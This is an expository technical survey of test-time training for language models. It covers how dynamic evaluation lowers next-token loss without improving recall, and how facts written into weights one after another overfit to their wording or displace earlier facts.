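The video model had to train on a substitute task because it had no correct labels while it ran. A language model doesn't need a substitute, because the next word in the text is the correct answer. That word arrives right after the prediction, so the same loss can score the model and then train it. A frozen copy reading the same text gives a fair comparison, since any difference in total loss comes from the updates.

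### How dynamic evaluation works

Dynamic evaluation applies the predict-then-update loop to a trained language model as it reads a text it has not seen. The program splits the text into chunks, often of 128 tokens. It scores the model's predictions for one chunk, takes one small gradient step on that chunk, and uses the updated weights to predict the next.

Suppose one word in 200 of a novel is the main character's name, and the frozen model gives this name a probability of 1 in 100,000 at every word. (A real model would also use the name's earlier appearances in its context window, which this example ignores.) The frozen model's loss is 11.5 nats (units of natural-log loss) each time the name appears. If the updates raise the probability to 1 in 200, that loss falls to 5.3 nats. The loss on the other 199 words rises by about one nat in total, because the name takes probability away from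 them. The net reduction is about 5.2 nats for every 200 words, or 0.026 per word.

When the next book begins, the name stops appearing, and its raised probability adds about 0.005 nats per word to the loss until further updates lower it. Expecting a word that never comes raises the loss much less than failing to expect one that does. Updating can therefore lower the total loss even if it leaves the model badly adjusted to the text that follows.

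### From recurrent networks to transformers

Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010) introduced the method for neural language models in *Recurrent neural network based language model*. Their recurrent networks carried a summary of earlier words from one step to the next. Mikolov and colleagues argued that this summary changes too quickly to hold long-term information, such as a repeated name, so the network should store that information in its weights by continuing to train during testing. A network can also generalise from such updates. For example, if it treats "dog" and "cat" as related, frequent appearances of "dog" raise the probability of "cat".

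Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 100 words. On held-out newspaper text, updating the weights after every word lowered the perplexity of three combined networks from 151 to 128.

In speech recognition, Mikolov and colleagues used the networks, together with a conventional model based on word counts, to choose among candidate transcripts. Updating reduced the share of wrong words from 11.0% to 10.7% on one test set but raised it from 15.5% to 16.3% on another. They attributed the increase to the order of the sentences in the second set. The updates fitted the network to one sentence, and the next was unrelated to it. They also warned that a speech recogniser that updates this way trains on its own transcripts, which contain errors.

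Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, added a remedy for outdated updates. After each chunk, their rule takes a gradient step and also pulls the weights part of the way back to their trained values:

θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the loss on the chunk) + λ(θ₀ − θ)

Here θ is the current weights, θ₀ the trained weights, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the pull toward θ₀. The effect of each update is multiplied by 1 − λ with every chunk. With λ = 0.01 and chunks of five words, half of an update's effect is gone after about 350 words. This gradual reset limits the learner's memory, as a constant learning rate does when tracking a moving mean. On newspaper text, the pull lowered perplexity from 75.6 to 74.8, a small part of the total improvement from 85.6 to 71.7. Most of the rest came from the updates themselves and from scaling the step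 for each weight by the typical size of its gradient.

The gain was larger when neighbouring passages had more in common. With a stronger network, updating the weights cut perplexity from 57.7 to 51.1 on the newspaper text and from 66.1 to 44.3 on a set of Wikipedia articles in their original order. The researchers suggest that updating exploits regularities that neighbouring articles share.

The researchers also measured how quickly updating the weights gave an advantage, using a network trained on mostly English Wikipedia text. On new Wikipedia passages, the updated network was clearly better than the frozen one after a few hundred characters, and its advantage peaked after 2,000 to 3,000. On Spanish parliamentary speeches, the advantage was much larger and still growing after several thousand characters. When both networks had to continue a Spanish text, the frozen one soon switched to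 English, while the updated one produced some real Spanish words and many invented ones that looked Spanish.

Stronger models gained less from dynamic evaluation. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models*, Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2019) applied the method to Transformer-XL, a transformer that can also attend to stored information from earlier segments. Loss on Wikipedia text fell by about 5%, from 0.993 to 0.940 bits per character, compared with 13% for the earlier recurrent network on nearly the same data. On WikiText-103, a larger set of articles, perplexity fell from 18.1 to 16.4. The method worked best there with no pull towards the trained weights, so outdated updates did not noticeably harm the model on that text. The researchers chose these settings on validation text separate from the test text.

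A much simpler procedure worked about as well. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) reports that continuing ordinary training for one pass over the WikiText-103 test set lowered perplexity from 17.6 to 16.1. But the technique fell out of fashion, which Gwern attributes to a preference for models that are simple to deploy and for throughput over quality. A service that reads many texts at once needs a separate copy of the updated weights for each. Krause and colleagues had addressed this problem in 2017 by updating only 250,000 added parameters, about 0.5% of the usual number, which gave about two thirds of the full gain.

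Some data compressors also train as they run, and they can start from untrained weights. Mikolov and colleagues cite Matt Mahoney's work on neural text compression from 2000, and Fabrice Bellard's NNCP is a later example. The size of a compressor's output is close to its total next-step loss, including the loss from poor early predictions, so it depends on how quickly the program learned as well as how well it predicts by the end.

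### A hundred books in a row

Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, tested what happens when the text changes abruptly. They trained transformers with 150 million to 1 billion parameters on web pages and then on books from PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. The models then read 100 unseen PG-19 books one after another, a total of 11.8 million tokens. They processed 128 new tokens at a time and could attend to the previous 2,048. The researchers compared a frozen model with one that updated throughout and one that updated but returned to its starting weights at the beginning of each book.

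| Model | Total loss, million nats | Saving over the frozen model, million nats |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 26.73 | – |
| Updated continuously | 26.38 | 0.35 |
| Updated, reset at each book | 26.20 | 0.53 |

On average, updating the weights saved about 5,300 nats per book when they were reset between books, and about 3,500, or about a third less, when they were carried from one book to the next.

The losses at the start of each book explain the difference. Just after a new book began, the continuously updated model often predicted worse than the frozen one. Both had the same design and starting weights, and neither had seen the new book, so the gap must have come from the updates on earlier books. This is direct evidence that the updated model had specialised in what it read recently, which is what practitioners usually mean by overfitting. Scoring each token before training on it revealed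 the problem but did not prevent it.

The harm may have come from learning real patterns of one book rather than noise, such as a character's name or an author's favourite phrases, which become misleading only when the book ends. Updating still beat not updating because the books are long, about 118,000 tokens on average. The updated model often needed a few thousand tokens to gain a clear advantage, so it could benefit for most of each book.

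A reset also throws away anything useful the model learned from earlier books. Resetting worked better here probably because the models had already trained on many books of the same kind, so one more book added little general knowledge. On a stream that differs more from the training data, resets could discard more useful knowledge. Resetting also requires knowing where the boundaries are, and Rannen-Triki and colleagues list automatic detection of reset points as an open problem.

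They also varied how often the model used each token. In one version, the chunks overlapped by half, so each token contributed to two gradient steps. The total loss was generally 20,000 to 70,000 nats higher than when the model used each token once, a small difference of at most about 0.006 nats per token.

Updating helped most when the test text was unfamiliar. Training on more books beforehand reduced the advantage over the frozen model, but the advantage levelled off without disappearing. For the same amount of computation, models trained only on web pages predicted better with a 512-token window and updates than with a 2,048-token window. After enough training on books, the longer window was better.

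### Current open models

In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) repeated the experiment on open models released for general use. For each chunk of 128 tokens, the program scored the chunk and then took one gradient step. It reset the weights at the start of each document. It updated only one matrix per block, and only in the last quarter of the model's blocks (its stacked layers). The models could attend to the latest 2,048 tokens.

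The size of the gain depended on how a model handles its context. In standard softmax attention, the model compares its current position with every earlier token in the window and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. In three out of four blocks, hybrid models instead use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size matrix and updates it with every token. The table gives the reduction in loss on books from PG-19, at the best learning rate Saka found for each model.

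| Model | Attention | Books | Gain, nats per token | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Softmax | 98 | 0.216 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Softmax | 20 | 0.227 | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Softmax | 20 | 0.145 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Hybrid | 20 | 0.012 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid | 10 | 0.019 | 0.8% |

Every model in the table improved on every book. The two Qwen3 models also improved on all 100 American court opinions, by about 7%. These gains are larger than the 2% in the earlier experiment, probably because nobody had trained these models specially on old books. The gain grew as the model read. For Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 0.13 nats per token in the first tenth of a book to 0.24 in the last.

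A longer context window did not provide the same benefit. On 20 books, the frozen Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.093 with a window of about 2,000 tokens and 3.091 with one of 32,000. The updated model had a loss of 2.922 with the short window. Saka's explanation is that attention can copy earlier text, whereas gradient steps shift all of the model's predictions towards the document's vocabulary and style.

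Saka argues that hybrid models gain little because their linear-attention blocks already make this kind of adjustment. These blocks update a matrix using a rule that closely resembles a gradient step on a single layer. The comparison between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B supports this, but the two models are separate releases, so other differences may contribute.

The effect of the learning rate on Qwen3-1.7B resembles the trade-off for a learner tracking a moving mean:

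| Learning rate | Gain, nats per token |
|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.121 |
| 0.001 | 0.171 |
| 0.003 | 0.203 |
| 0.01 | 0.219 |
| 0.03 | 0.209 |

At low learning rates, the model adapts too slowly to get the full benefit. At a rate of 0.03, it did worse than the frozen model during the first tenth of the book, then recovered. The hybrid Qwen3.5-4B was more sensitive to the rate, and at 0.01, the best rate for Qwen3-1.7B, updating made it worse on all 12 books tested. A model that fills in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one diverged on its first book at 0.01, with its loss rising from 9.3 to 41.6. It improved by 8% with a lower rate and a cap on the size of each update.

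With four steps on each chunk instead of one, the gain fell from 0.219 to 0.183 nats on the books and from 0.155 to 0.119 on court opinions. After the first step, the weights already depend on the chunk, so Aitchison's argument about fresh data does not apply to later steps. The loss on the current chunk can keep falling while the predictions for the next one get worse. The four-step version also capped the size of its updates and used the learning rate that was best for one step, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of repetition.

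Another variation took larger steps on more surprising text, on the theory that the model could learn more from it. At a learning rate of 0.001, the gain fell from 0.171 to 0.144, partly because the average step was smaller. Saka notes that the most surprising tokens in a court opinion are docket numbers. They produce a large loss, but learning them does little to improve later predictions.

Saka and Rannen-Triki and colleagues both report results at the learning rate that worked best on the evaluation text. This favours updating, because a frozen model has no learning rate to choose, and someone running a live model has to pick the rate before the text arrives. The bias is probably small in Saka's main result, because the sweep for Qwen3-1.7B covered 20 books and the gain at the chosen rate was almost the same on the other 78. The larger practical risk is using a rate that suits one model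 or text on another, as the hybrid model's losses show.

### Lower loss without better recall

A model can get better at predicting the next token without storing what it read. Saka tested for storage with questions about documents longer than 2,048 tokens. A frozen model answered with either the whole document or only its last 2,048 tokens in the context window. An updated model trained on the whole document as it read, then answered with only the last 2,048 tokens in its window. If the updates had stored the missing content, the updated model should have answered more accurately than the frozen model given the same 2,048 tokens.

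The table shows the 27-billion-parameter hybrid model's share of correct answers. RULER includes tasks such as finding a string hidden in a long text, BABILong has questions about facts scattered through long passages, and LongBench-v2 has multiple-choice questions on real documents.

| Test | Whole document | Last part only | Last part, after updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 87% | 40% | 38% |
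| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | 67% | 23% | 23% |
| LongBench-v2 | 64% | 42% | 44% |

The updates recovered essentially nothing. Results were similar for the 4-billion-parameter softmax model, even though updating had reduced its loss much more. On RULER at 16,000 tokens, that model answered 81% of questions correctly with the whole document and 18% with only the last part, whether or not it had updated its weights. In an early run on 60 questions from LongBench-v2, updating appeared to recover 5 points, but in a larger run on 149 questions it recovered 1.3 points. A single update on a newly stated fact also did not change the model's answers about that fact.

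Next-step loss averages over every token. Nearly every token reflects a document's vocabulary and style, but a detail such as a contract date may affect only one or two. A model can therefore lower this loss a great deal without retaining any individual detail, so a low loss is poor evidence that it can correctly answer questions about what it read.

### Training the starting weights for later updates

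Ordinary training produces weights that predict well as they stand. It does not look for weights from which a gradient step on one passage will improve predictions on the next. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* changes the training objective to include the updates. The program treats each training text as if it were a test, with the model predicting a chunk, updating on it and predicting the next. It then adjusts the starting weights W₀ to reduce the total loss recorded along the way:

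loss(W₀) = average over chunks i of the loss of Wᵢ₋₁ on chunk i

Each Wᵢ₋₁ results from earlier updates that began from W₀, so the program has to compute how a change in W₀ would alter all those updates. This requires gradients of gradients. The procedure is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. It discourages updates that fit one chunk at the expense of later ones, because the training loss includes the later chunks. This protection is learned from the training texts, so it may not hold for a stream that differs from them.

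The researchers demonstrated the difference with a small transformer that had no attention layers and therefore no direct access to earlier tokens. After ordinary training, updating its weights while it read lowered the loss only slightly. When the starting weights had been trained specifically for such updates, the same procedure brought the loss almost to the level of a model with full attention.

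Updating large models after every token caused two problems. The gradient from one token can be very large by chance, so a run of such updates may become unstable, and the processor cannot handle the tokens in parallel. The researchers therefore averaged the gradient over batches of about 1,000 tokens. An attention window of about 8,000 tokens let the model use text that had not yet been used to update its weights. Larger batches gave worse predictions because the model updated less often, and smaller ones were too slow and unstable to study easily.

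The method also limits which weights can change. In the last quarter of the blocks, it updates one multilayer perceptron (MLP) per block, a part that processes one position at a time. A second MLP in each of these blocks stays frozen while the model reads and is meant as a "safe" store for knowledge from the original training. Like a reset, this limits the harm that recent text can do to older knowledge, but it protects some of the weights instead of restoring all of them.

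A 3-billion-parameter model using the method predicted books better than a transformer with full attention at every context length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. Most of its advantage in prediction came early in each text, even before the first update. The researchers suggest that ordinary weights have to work for every kind of text that might follow, while these weights only have to suit the current passage because later updates can adapt them to the rest.

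Training the starting weights improved the model's predictions, but its recall remained poor. When a passkey was hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens, the model with full attention found it 99% of the time. The updated model found it 6% of the time, about as often as a model with the same short window and no updates (7%). The researchers attribute this to compression, which leaves out details that seem irrelevant.

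The model can also train on text it writes itself. In one test, it read 8,000 tokens of a book and wrote another 8,000, updating its weights throughout. A separate language model assigned the result a higher probability than text from the model with full attention, and the researchers found about 20 samples reasonable. The test was too short to rule out errors that build up over a longer period. The method also takes 3.4 times as long to train as a full-attention model on texts of 8,000 tokens.

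### Adding updates to existing models

*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a new model from scratch by updating the final matrix of existing MLPs while the model reads. For each token, the method computes a change that links the model's internal state to information about the tokens that follow. It applies the changes from one chunk only when the model moves on to the next, so no update gives the model information about a token it has yet to predict. It resets the matrix at the end of each document.

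The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 35 billion more tokens with these updates, and compared it with a copy trained on the same data without them. On RULER, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, but fell slightly at 4,000. These gains differ from Saka's null result, probably because the model had a chance to learn how to use the updates. The gains are modest, however, and this model kept its full attention. In separate tests, chunks of 512 and 1,024 tokens worked better than smaller or larger ones.

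*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* uses a different target for the updates, the model's own internal state one token later. With 0.1 to 2 billion tokens of extra training, the method improved average RULER scores by 2.9 to 4.1 points on four models. With the same amount of training, In-Place Test-Time Training lowered all four models' scores by 1.7 to 8.5 points relative to their released versions. Extra training without updates while reading also lowered the scores of three of the four models, so much of the drop probably came from the training itself. These runs also used far fewer tokens than the 35 billion that Feng and colleagues used.

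This study also gives an example of an update that fits the wrong thing. After reading a prompt, the method computes one change to the weights that should map each internal state to the next. A crude version adds up the links between states without correcting for how often each pattern occurs, so frequent patterns dominate the change. On Llama-3.1-8B, this version reduced the average RULER score from 55.8 to 12.6. Correcting for frequency raised the score to 56.1, and adding a penalty on the size of the change, a standard defence against overfitting, raised it to 59.7. The penalty accounted for nearly all of the improvement over the released version on this model, but it made almost no difference on Qwen3-4B.

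### More steps, a closer fit and worse predictions

Some models have a layer that updates its own weights as the model reads. In layers with key-value binding, each token produces key, value and query vectors. A gradient step updates a small network inside the layer to bring its output for the key closer to the value. The layer then applies the updated network to the query. Many researchers have described this as memorising the context and then looking things up in it.

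In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) increased the number of gradient steps in trained models of this type and changed nothing else. With more steps, the small network fitted the keys and values better, but the full model performed worse. This happened both in language modelling and in generating new views of a scene from existing images.

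Liu and colleagues explain this apparent overfitting as a mismatch between these layers and the rest of the model. They show mathematically that the layers behave as a form of linear attention, and that the number of steps helps determine what the attention computes. The rest of the model learned to work with the number of steps used in training, so changing it later causes a mismatch even if the small network hasn't fitted any noise.

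In the simplest case, the small network is a single matrix that starts at zero, and each update adds the product of a key and its value. The output for a query is then the sum of all the earlier values, each multiplied by how well its key matches the query, which is linear attention. If every update subtracted the product instead, the output would change sign, and the rest of the model could learn to compensate by reversing the sign of the values.

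Liu and colleagues tested this prediction by training new models whose layers used gradient ascent, which makes the fit worse. The language model's perplexity was 16.19, compared with 16.43 for the normal version, and the results on images were also about the same. If the layers worked by memorising keys and values, the worse fit should have hurt performance badly. Updating only the last layer of the small network lowered perplexity to 15.93, and reducing the whole mechanism to standard linear attention raised it only to 16.80.

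The gradient-ascent result makes it hard to treat a close fit to the context as the purpose of these layers, which weakens the case for calling the extra steps overfitting. But a model trained with one step and run with several could still be harmed by both overfitting and the mismatch in step count. Training a separate model for each number of steps would remove the mismatch and show whether any harm remained. The analysis applies only to key-value binding, not to end-to-end test-time training, whose updates reduce the next-token loss itself.

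Saka's comparison of one step with four is less open to this objection. Those models had not been trained for a particular number of updates, and the steps reduced the same next-token loss used to measure the result. Overfitting to the current chunk is therefore a more plausible explanation there, although a test that tuned the learning rate separately for four steps would be more convincing.

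## Whether facts learned one after another can be used and kept

Updating a language model while it reads lowers its next-token loss but does little to improve its recall of specific details. Several researchers have therefore tried to store chosen facts by training on each one until the model can state it. They then test whether the model can use the fact, and whether it can still do so after learning others.

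### Reciting a fact and using it

Suppose a model trains on a sentence stating that Zorvathine, an invented metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model can recite the fact if it completes the sentence or answers a question worded much like it. It can use the fact if it also answers questions the sentence doesn't answer directly, such as how to turn a solid lump of Zorvathine into liquid.

The loss on the sentence falls whether the model learns the fact or only the wording, so it cannot be used to tell which the model has learned. If the model at first gives each of the last four tokens a probability of 1%, their total loss is 18.4 nats. After enough training it might give each of them 99%, for a total of 0.04. It can do this by learning to predict those tokens from the words just before them, without any change in its answers about how to melt the metal.

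Next-step loss has the same weakness unless the stream returns to the fact in another form. A model can predict a news agency's sentence by recitation if it reappears word for word on a second site, and if the fact never comes up again, the stream provides no test of it.

Experiments confirm that a falling training loss is a poor guide to performance. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, trained a model on eight Python libraries, one at a time. Performance rose by about 10.7 points on libraries that were largely unfamiliar to the model, but by only 2.7 points on the most familiar one, even though training loss fell normally there too. Shah, Ghazi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?*, report that models can retrieve individual new facts but do poorly on questions that require several steps of reasoning from them.

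### Twenty invented facts in a row

The most detailed study of both use and retention is *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, most of which contradict what the model would expect. For each fact they prepared five types of question that the original model could not answer. For Zorvathine the questions were roughly these:

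| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is odd about its response to temperature? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | Which change of state happens when it gets colder than that? | Melting |
| Application | How could someone liquefy a solid sample? | By cooling it |
| Composition | Could a solid container made of it hold liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | Does cooling make it melt or freeze? | Melt |

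The composition question also requires the model to know that liquid nitrogen is extremely cold.

The researchers compared training on repeated copies of a bare statement of the fact with training on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, worked implications and contrasts with what one would normally expect. In the main experiments, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, on each fact and merged it into the model before training on the next one.

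Each answer received two grades. Strict grading accepted only the conclusion the question asked for, while lenient grading also accepted a statement that implies it. A model that answers the application question by repeating that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passes only the lenient test. The difference between the two scores measures how often the model recites the fact without drawing the conclusion.

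Right after the model had learned a fact, this gap was 26 to 28 points with repeated statements and 3 to 4 points with varied examples. The result was similar in an 8-billion-parameter model and when the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Longer training on the same sentence did not close the gap. Accuracy on counterfactual questions stayed at 21–23% from 24 to 192 training steps, compared with 45–50% for varied examples. Repetition was better for recall questions, with 97% accuracy after 24 steps, compared with 88% after 96 steps for varied examples.

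The varied examples included worked implications, which may have given away the answers. The researchers checked this by training on 24 examples that only asked for the fact or restated it. The gap was 5.4 points, compared with 27.4 for the repeated statement, so varied wording accounts for most of the improvement. Even so, training on varied examples gave only about 60% on composition questions, against 83% when the fact was in the prompt.

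The researchers then wrote twenty facts into the model one after another and tested the earlier ones. Under strict grading, accuracy was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, it was 2.9% and 36.8%. In longer sequences, accuracy with varied examples levelled off at 25–28% by the hundredth fact. The researchers also tried distillation, which trains the model to match the outputs of a copy that has the fact in its prompt. Accuracy with three versions of this method was 13%, 27% and 31%.

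### How later facts displace earlier ones

These results might suggest that varied examples store a fact more durably. To test this, the researchers varied the training data for the earlier facts and for the later ones separately. The table gives strict accuracy on the earlier facts:

| Data for the earlier facts | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
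| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average, whereas using them for the earlier facts lowered it by 2.4. How well the model retained a fact therefore depended almost entirely on how it learned later facts. Across fifteen training recipes, a larger gap between lenient and strict scores correlated with poorer retention. But each recipe was used for both earlier and later facts, so the correlation cannot show whether the training on earlier or later facts mattered.

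The advantage of varied data may come partly from smaller changes to the weights. The weights move further overall in 24 steps on one repeated sentence than in 24 steps spread over varied examples, and earlier work links larger movements to more forgetting. The experiment did not control for the size of the updates.

The model kept traces of the facts it lost. In the runs with repeated statements, there were 54 cases in which the model could no longer correctly answer any question about a fact, but the original statement still had a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. For example, if learning raised a statement's log-probability from −40 to −10, keeping 69% of that gain would leave it at about −19.

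Of the model's 327 wrong answers to these questions, 225 contained material from a fact it had learned later. For example, when asked about Zorvathine, it might reply with a statement about another invented thing. This suggests that the later facts had partly taken over the model's responses to questions about earlier ones. *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun, Aksitov et al., 2025) describes a similar effect called priming, in which a model that has learned a new fact may apply it in unrelated contexts.

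The evidence for lost access is indirect, because a statement can stay probable even if the model can no longer draw conclusions from it, and the researchers did not recover the missing answers from the weights. Even with varied examples, the twenty updates also lowered the average score on 100 unrelated questions, covering mathematics, general knowledge and following a required format, from 81.0% to 62.3%. But when the researchers put a learned fact back in the prompt, the model answered 77% of the application and composition questions correctly, so it could still reason with the fact.

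It is uncertain how far these results apply to a real stream. The facts deliberately contradict the model's knowledge, the models are small, and the longest sequence has only a hundred facts. Real news often repeats an important fact in many wordings, which is closer to the varied examples. But a live system may have to absorb thousands of facts, and the drop from 46% after twenty facts to about a quarter after a hundred gives little reason to expect it would keep most of them.

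### Facts that depend on the layout of the question

Saka tried to store facts with the same kind of next-token training that had lowered loss on books. The first test used thirty statements from CounterFact, each of which replaces a true fact with a false one. After a single gradient step, Qwen3-4B answered 3% of rephrased questions correctly, the same as before training. After twenty passes at a learning rate of 0.01, it answered every question correctly in the training wording but only half of the rephrased ones, compared with 83% when the fact was in the prompt.

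This result complicates the claim that one-pass learners have nothing to overfit. After a single step, the model had not fit the wording, but it had not stored the fact either. It did store the fact after twenty passes, but much of what it stored was tied to the wording, and Aitchison's argument does not apply to a model that sees the same text more than once.

Saka also trained on each fact together with three question-and-answer pairs that the model had written about it. Accuracy on rephrased questions fell to 27%. This may still be consistent with the benefit of varied examples, since three pairs offer much less variety than 24 examples and the model's own pairs may have been poor.

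Layout mattered as much as wording. Saka trained a 27-billion-parameter hybrid model on 100 facts, each written as a plain question and answer. The model correctly answered 78% of rephrased questions in that layout. With the same weights, it answered only 30% when the questions were laid out as a chat, although it could answer 80% in the chat layout when the fact was in the prompt. A user who tested the model only in the training layout would greatly overestimate how well it could use the facts in conversation.

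Storing facts this way also damaged other abilities. Saka stored thirty facts in Qwen3-4B one after another without resetting the weights. Afterward, the model answered 70% of the questions in the training wording and 23% of the rephrased ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, accuracy under strict scoring fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Part of this drop came from format, since 94 of the 200 answers lacked the marker that the scoring program uses to find the final answer. Under more flexible scoring, accuracy fell from 86% to 72%. Saka attributes about 24 points of the loss to format and 14 to weaker reasoning. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed.

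Cutting the learning rate to a fifth did not solve the problem. The model answered only 10% of rephrased questions about the thirty facts, yet it still lost 36 points on GSM8K under strict scoring and 11 under flexible scoring.

### Training a decision instead of a sentence

Saka had more success training the model to act on a conclusion. In these experiments, a hidden rule sorted groups of three whole numbers by whether they met a condition, such as being in increasing order. After twenty passes over a sentence stating the rule, the model could recite it perfectly but sorted new groups no better than chance, scoring 0.50 on the ranking scale that Zhang and colleagues used for click models, where 1 is perfect.

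In the alternative method, the model first sorted fresh groups with the rule in its prompt. Training then adjusted its weights so that it gave similar judgments without the rule. Over 100 trials, each using one of 24 hidden rules, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.83 on new groups without the rule after training, compared with 0.84 with the rule in its prompt. A 9-billion-parameter hybrid model scored 0.88 in both conditions. One such update changed GSM8K accuracy by at most about 1.5 points.

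Saka concludes that whether a model keeps its general ability depends more on the training objective than on how much the weights change. But the GSM8K comparison does not isolate the objective, because thirty facts were written into a 4-billion-parameter model and only one rule into a model twice as large. The rule training also used many fresh cases, and the test required the same kind of judgment as the training, so the rule experiment is close to training on varied examples. It does not show whether a second rule would displace the first.

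The strength of the update mattered here too. With four times the learning rate and the true labels, a model learned its rule almost perfectly, but its score for following a different rule in its prompt fell from 0.77 to 0.59. The quality of the model's own judgments also limits the method. On CaseHOLD, a test of matching legal cases to their holdings, training on the model's own labels lowered accuracy from 0.690 to 0.655, while training on 1,024 correct labels raised it to 0.775.

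### Telling overfitting from forgetting

A model may fail to use a fact because it fitted the wording too closely or because later learning displaced the fact. Testing the model right after it learns the fact, and again after it learns other things, separates these causes. If the model can recite the fact but not use it in the first test, it has overfitted to the wording, since no later learning has happened yet. If it can use the fact in the first test but not in the second, it has forgotten the fact, at least in its behaviour.

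The gap of 26 to 28 points is therefore evidence of overfitting, because the researchers measured it after training on a single fact. Saka's scores on rephrased questions and in the chat layout are evidence of overfitting for the same reason. The near-total loss after twenty facts taught by repeated statements is mainly forgetting, since this kind of training gave almost perfect recall at first.

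Saka's sequence of thirty facts does not separate poor initial learning from later displacement. The last ten facts had little time to be displaced, yet the model answered only 30% of the rephrased questions about them, compared with 50% for facts learned alone. Some facts may therefore have been learned less well at first, although ten facts are too few to settle this.

Overfitting to one fact can also make a model forget another. When later training ties a sentence too loosely to its subject, the model may answer unrelated questions with that sentence. This would explain why varied examples for later facts protected earlier ones, and why so many wrong answers contained material learned later.

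Varied wording mainly helps a model use a new fact, while replay, which mixes earlier material into later training, helps it keep old ones. In Liu and colleagues' in-cell experiments, replaying a sample of the earlier material raised retention of the first group of facts, measured after five later updates, from 19.3% to 84.8%. But a model that learned 3,000 facts in sequence with replay recalled 31.0% of them, compared with 61.2% for a model that learned them all at once.

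Replay can also hide a loss of the ability to learn. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on six groups of facts in sequence, every earlier group ended with at least 92.8% of its initial score. But the initial score itself fell from 0.761 for the first group to 0.376 for the last. This loss is distinct from both overfitting and forgetting, and testing only old facts would miss it.

### Writing only to a separate memory table

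Another way to protect old knowledge is to limit which parameters can change. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) proposed updating only the slots in a model's built-in memory that a new fact activates unusually strongly compared with ordinary text. In 2026, several researchers applied a similar idea to n-gram tables, which some newer language models include. At each position, the model uses the last two or three tokens to look up rows in a very large table and adds the numbers in those rows to its internal calculations. If training changes only the rows the model looks up for a new fact, its output stays exactly the same for any input that uses none of those rows.

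The rows resemble the vectors for rare IDs in the click models, where the problem started when the upper layers learned to rely on vectors that already contained the answers. That cannot happen if the upper layers stay frozen. But rows can still conflict with one another, and the model may fail to retrieve a fact from a row when a question is worded differently.

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, measured how much three ways of updating a model disturb the rest of it. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters outside its table, learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, with 5,000 examples of each. Wu then measured how far the representations in the last layer before the output had moved on mathematics and code that the model had not trained on.

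| What the updates changed | Change on mathematics | Change on code | Rise in loss on earlier languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table only | 26% | 15% | 0.305 |
| A new adapter per language, merged | 64% | 35% | 0.157 |
| One adapter, trained throughout | 97% | 39% | 0.300 |

With the table, the change on mathematics reached 25% after the first language and then hardly grew. Later updates still moved the representations, but they largely cancelled one another. The languages still interfered with each other inside the table because some of them shared rows, and the model learned difficult languages less well than with adapters. Table updates therefore preserved general ability better than newly learned skills.

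A large internal change does not necessarily harm the model. The single adapter changed the mathematics representations most, yet the model's loss on mathematics fell by 0.10. The table updates left that loss almost unchanged, and the model still solved every coding problem it had solved before. Wu ran each method only once, so the size of the differences is less certain than their direction.

Researchers can also edit the table to make facts available in different wordings. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had the model write several phrasings of each fact, then calculated a single set of changes to the shared rows that would work for all of them, with larger penalties for changing rows that many other inputs use. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of unseen paraphrases. Ordinary training of the rows on only the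 original wording gave 99.0% and 59.1%. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

A wider range of phrasings helps partly because different words look up different rows. About 2% of the unseen paraphrases looked up none of the rows that Cai and colleagues had changed for the fact, and these paraphrases accounted for half of the paraphrase failures.

In *Writability and the Pathway*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) show that a model can recite facts it usually fails to use when answering questions. They added a new table to GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and trained the table's rows on 50 invented sentences. The model completed all 50 correctly, but when asked questions about the same facts, only 5.3% of its answers contained the right text. Training the shared weights that read the table raised this to between 22% and 29%. No answer passed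 a strict test that required the correct text and nothing else, but some of those failures may be due to format, because GPT-2 often continues a question with extra text.

Combining facts is harder still. *User as Engram* (2026) stored 16 facts about a user in table rows without changing the model's calculations at positions where the stored phrases did not occur, but it reports that this method cannot combine two facts. EngramEdit partly avoids the problem by having the model write out its reasoning, so that each intermediate step can include the words that look up the next fact. On questions requiring several edited facts, it was nearly three times as accurate as the best competing method.

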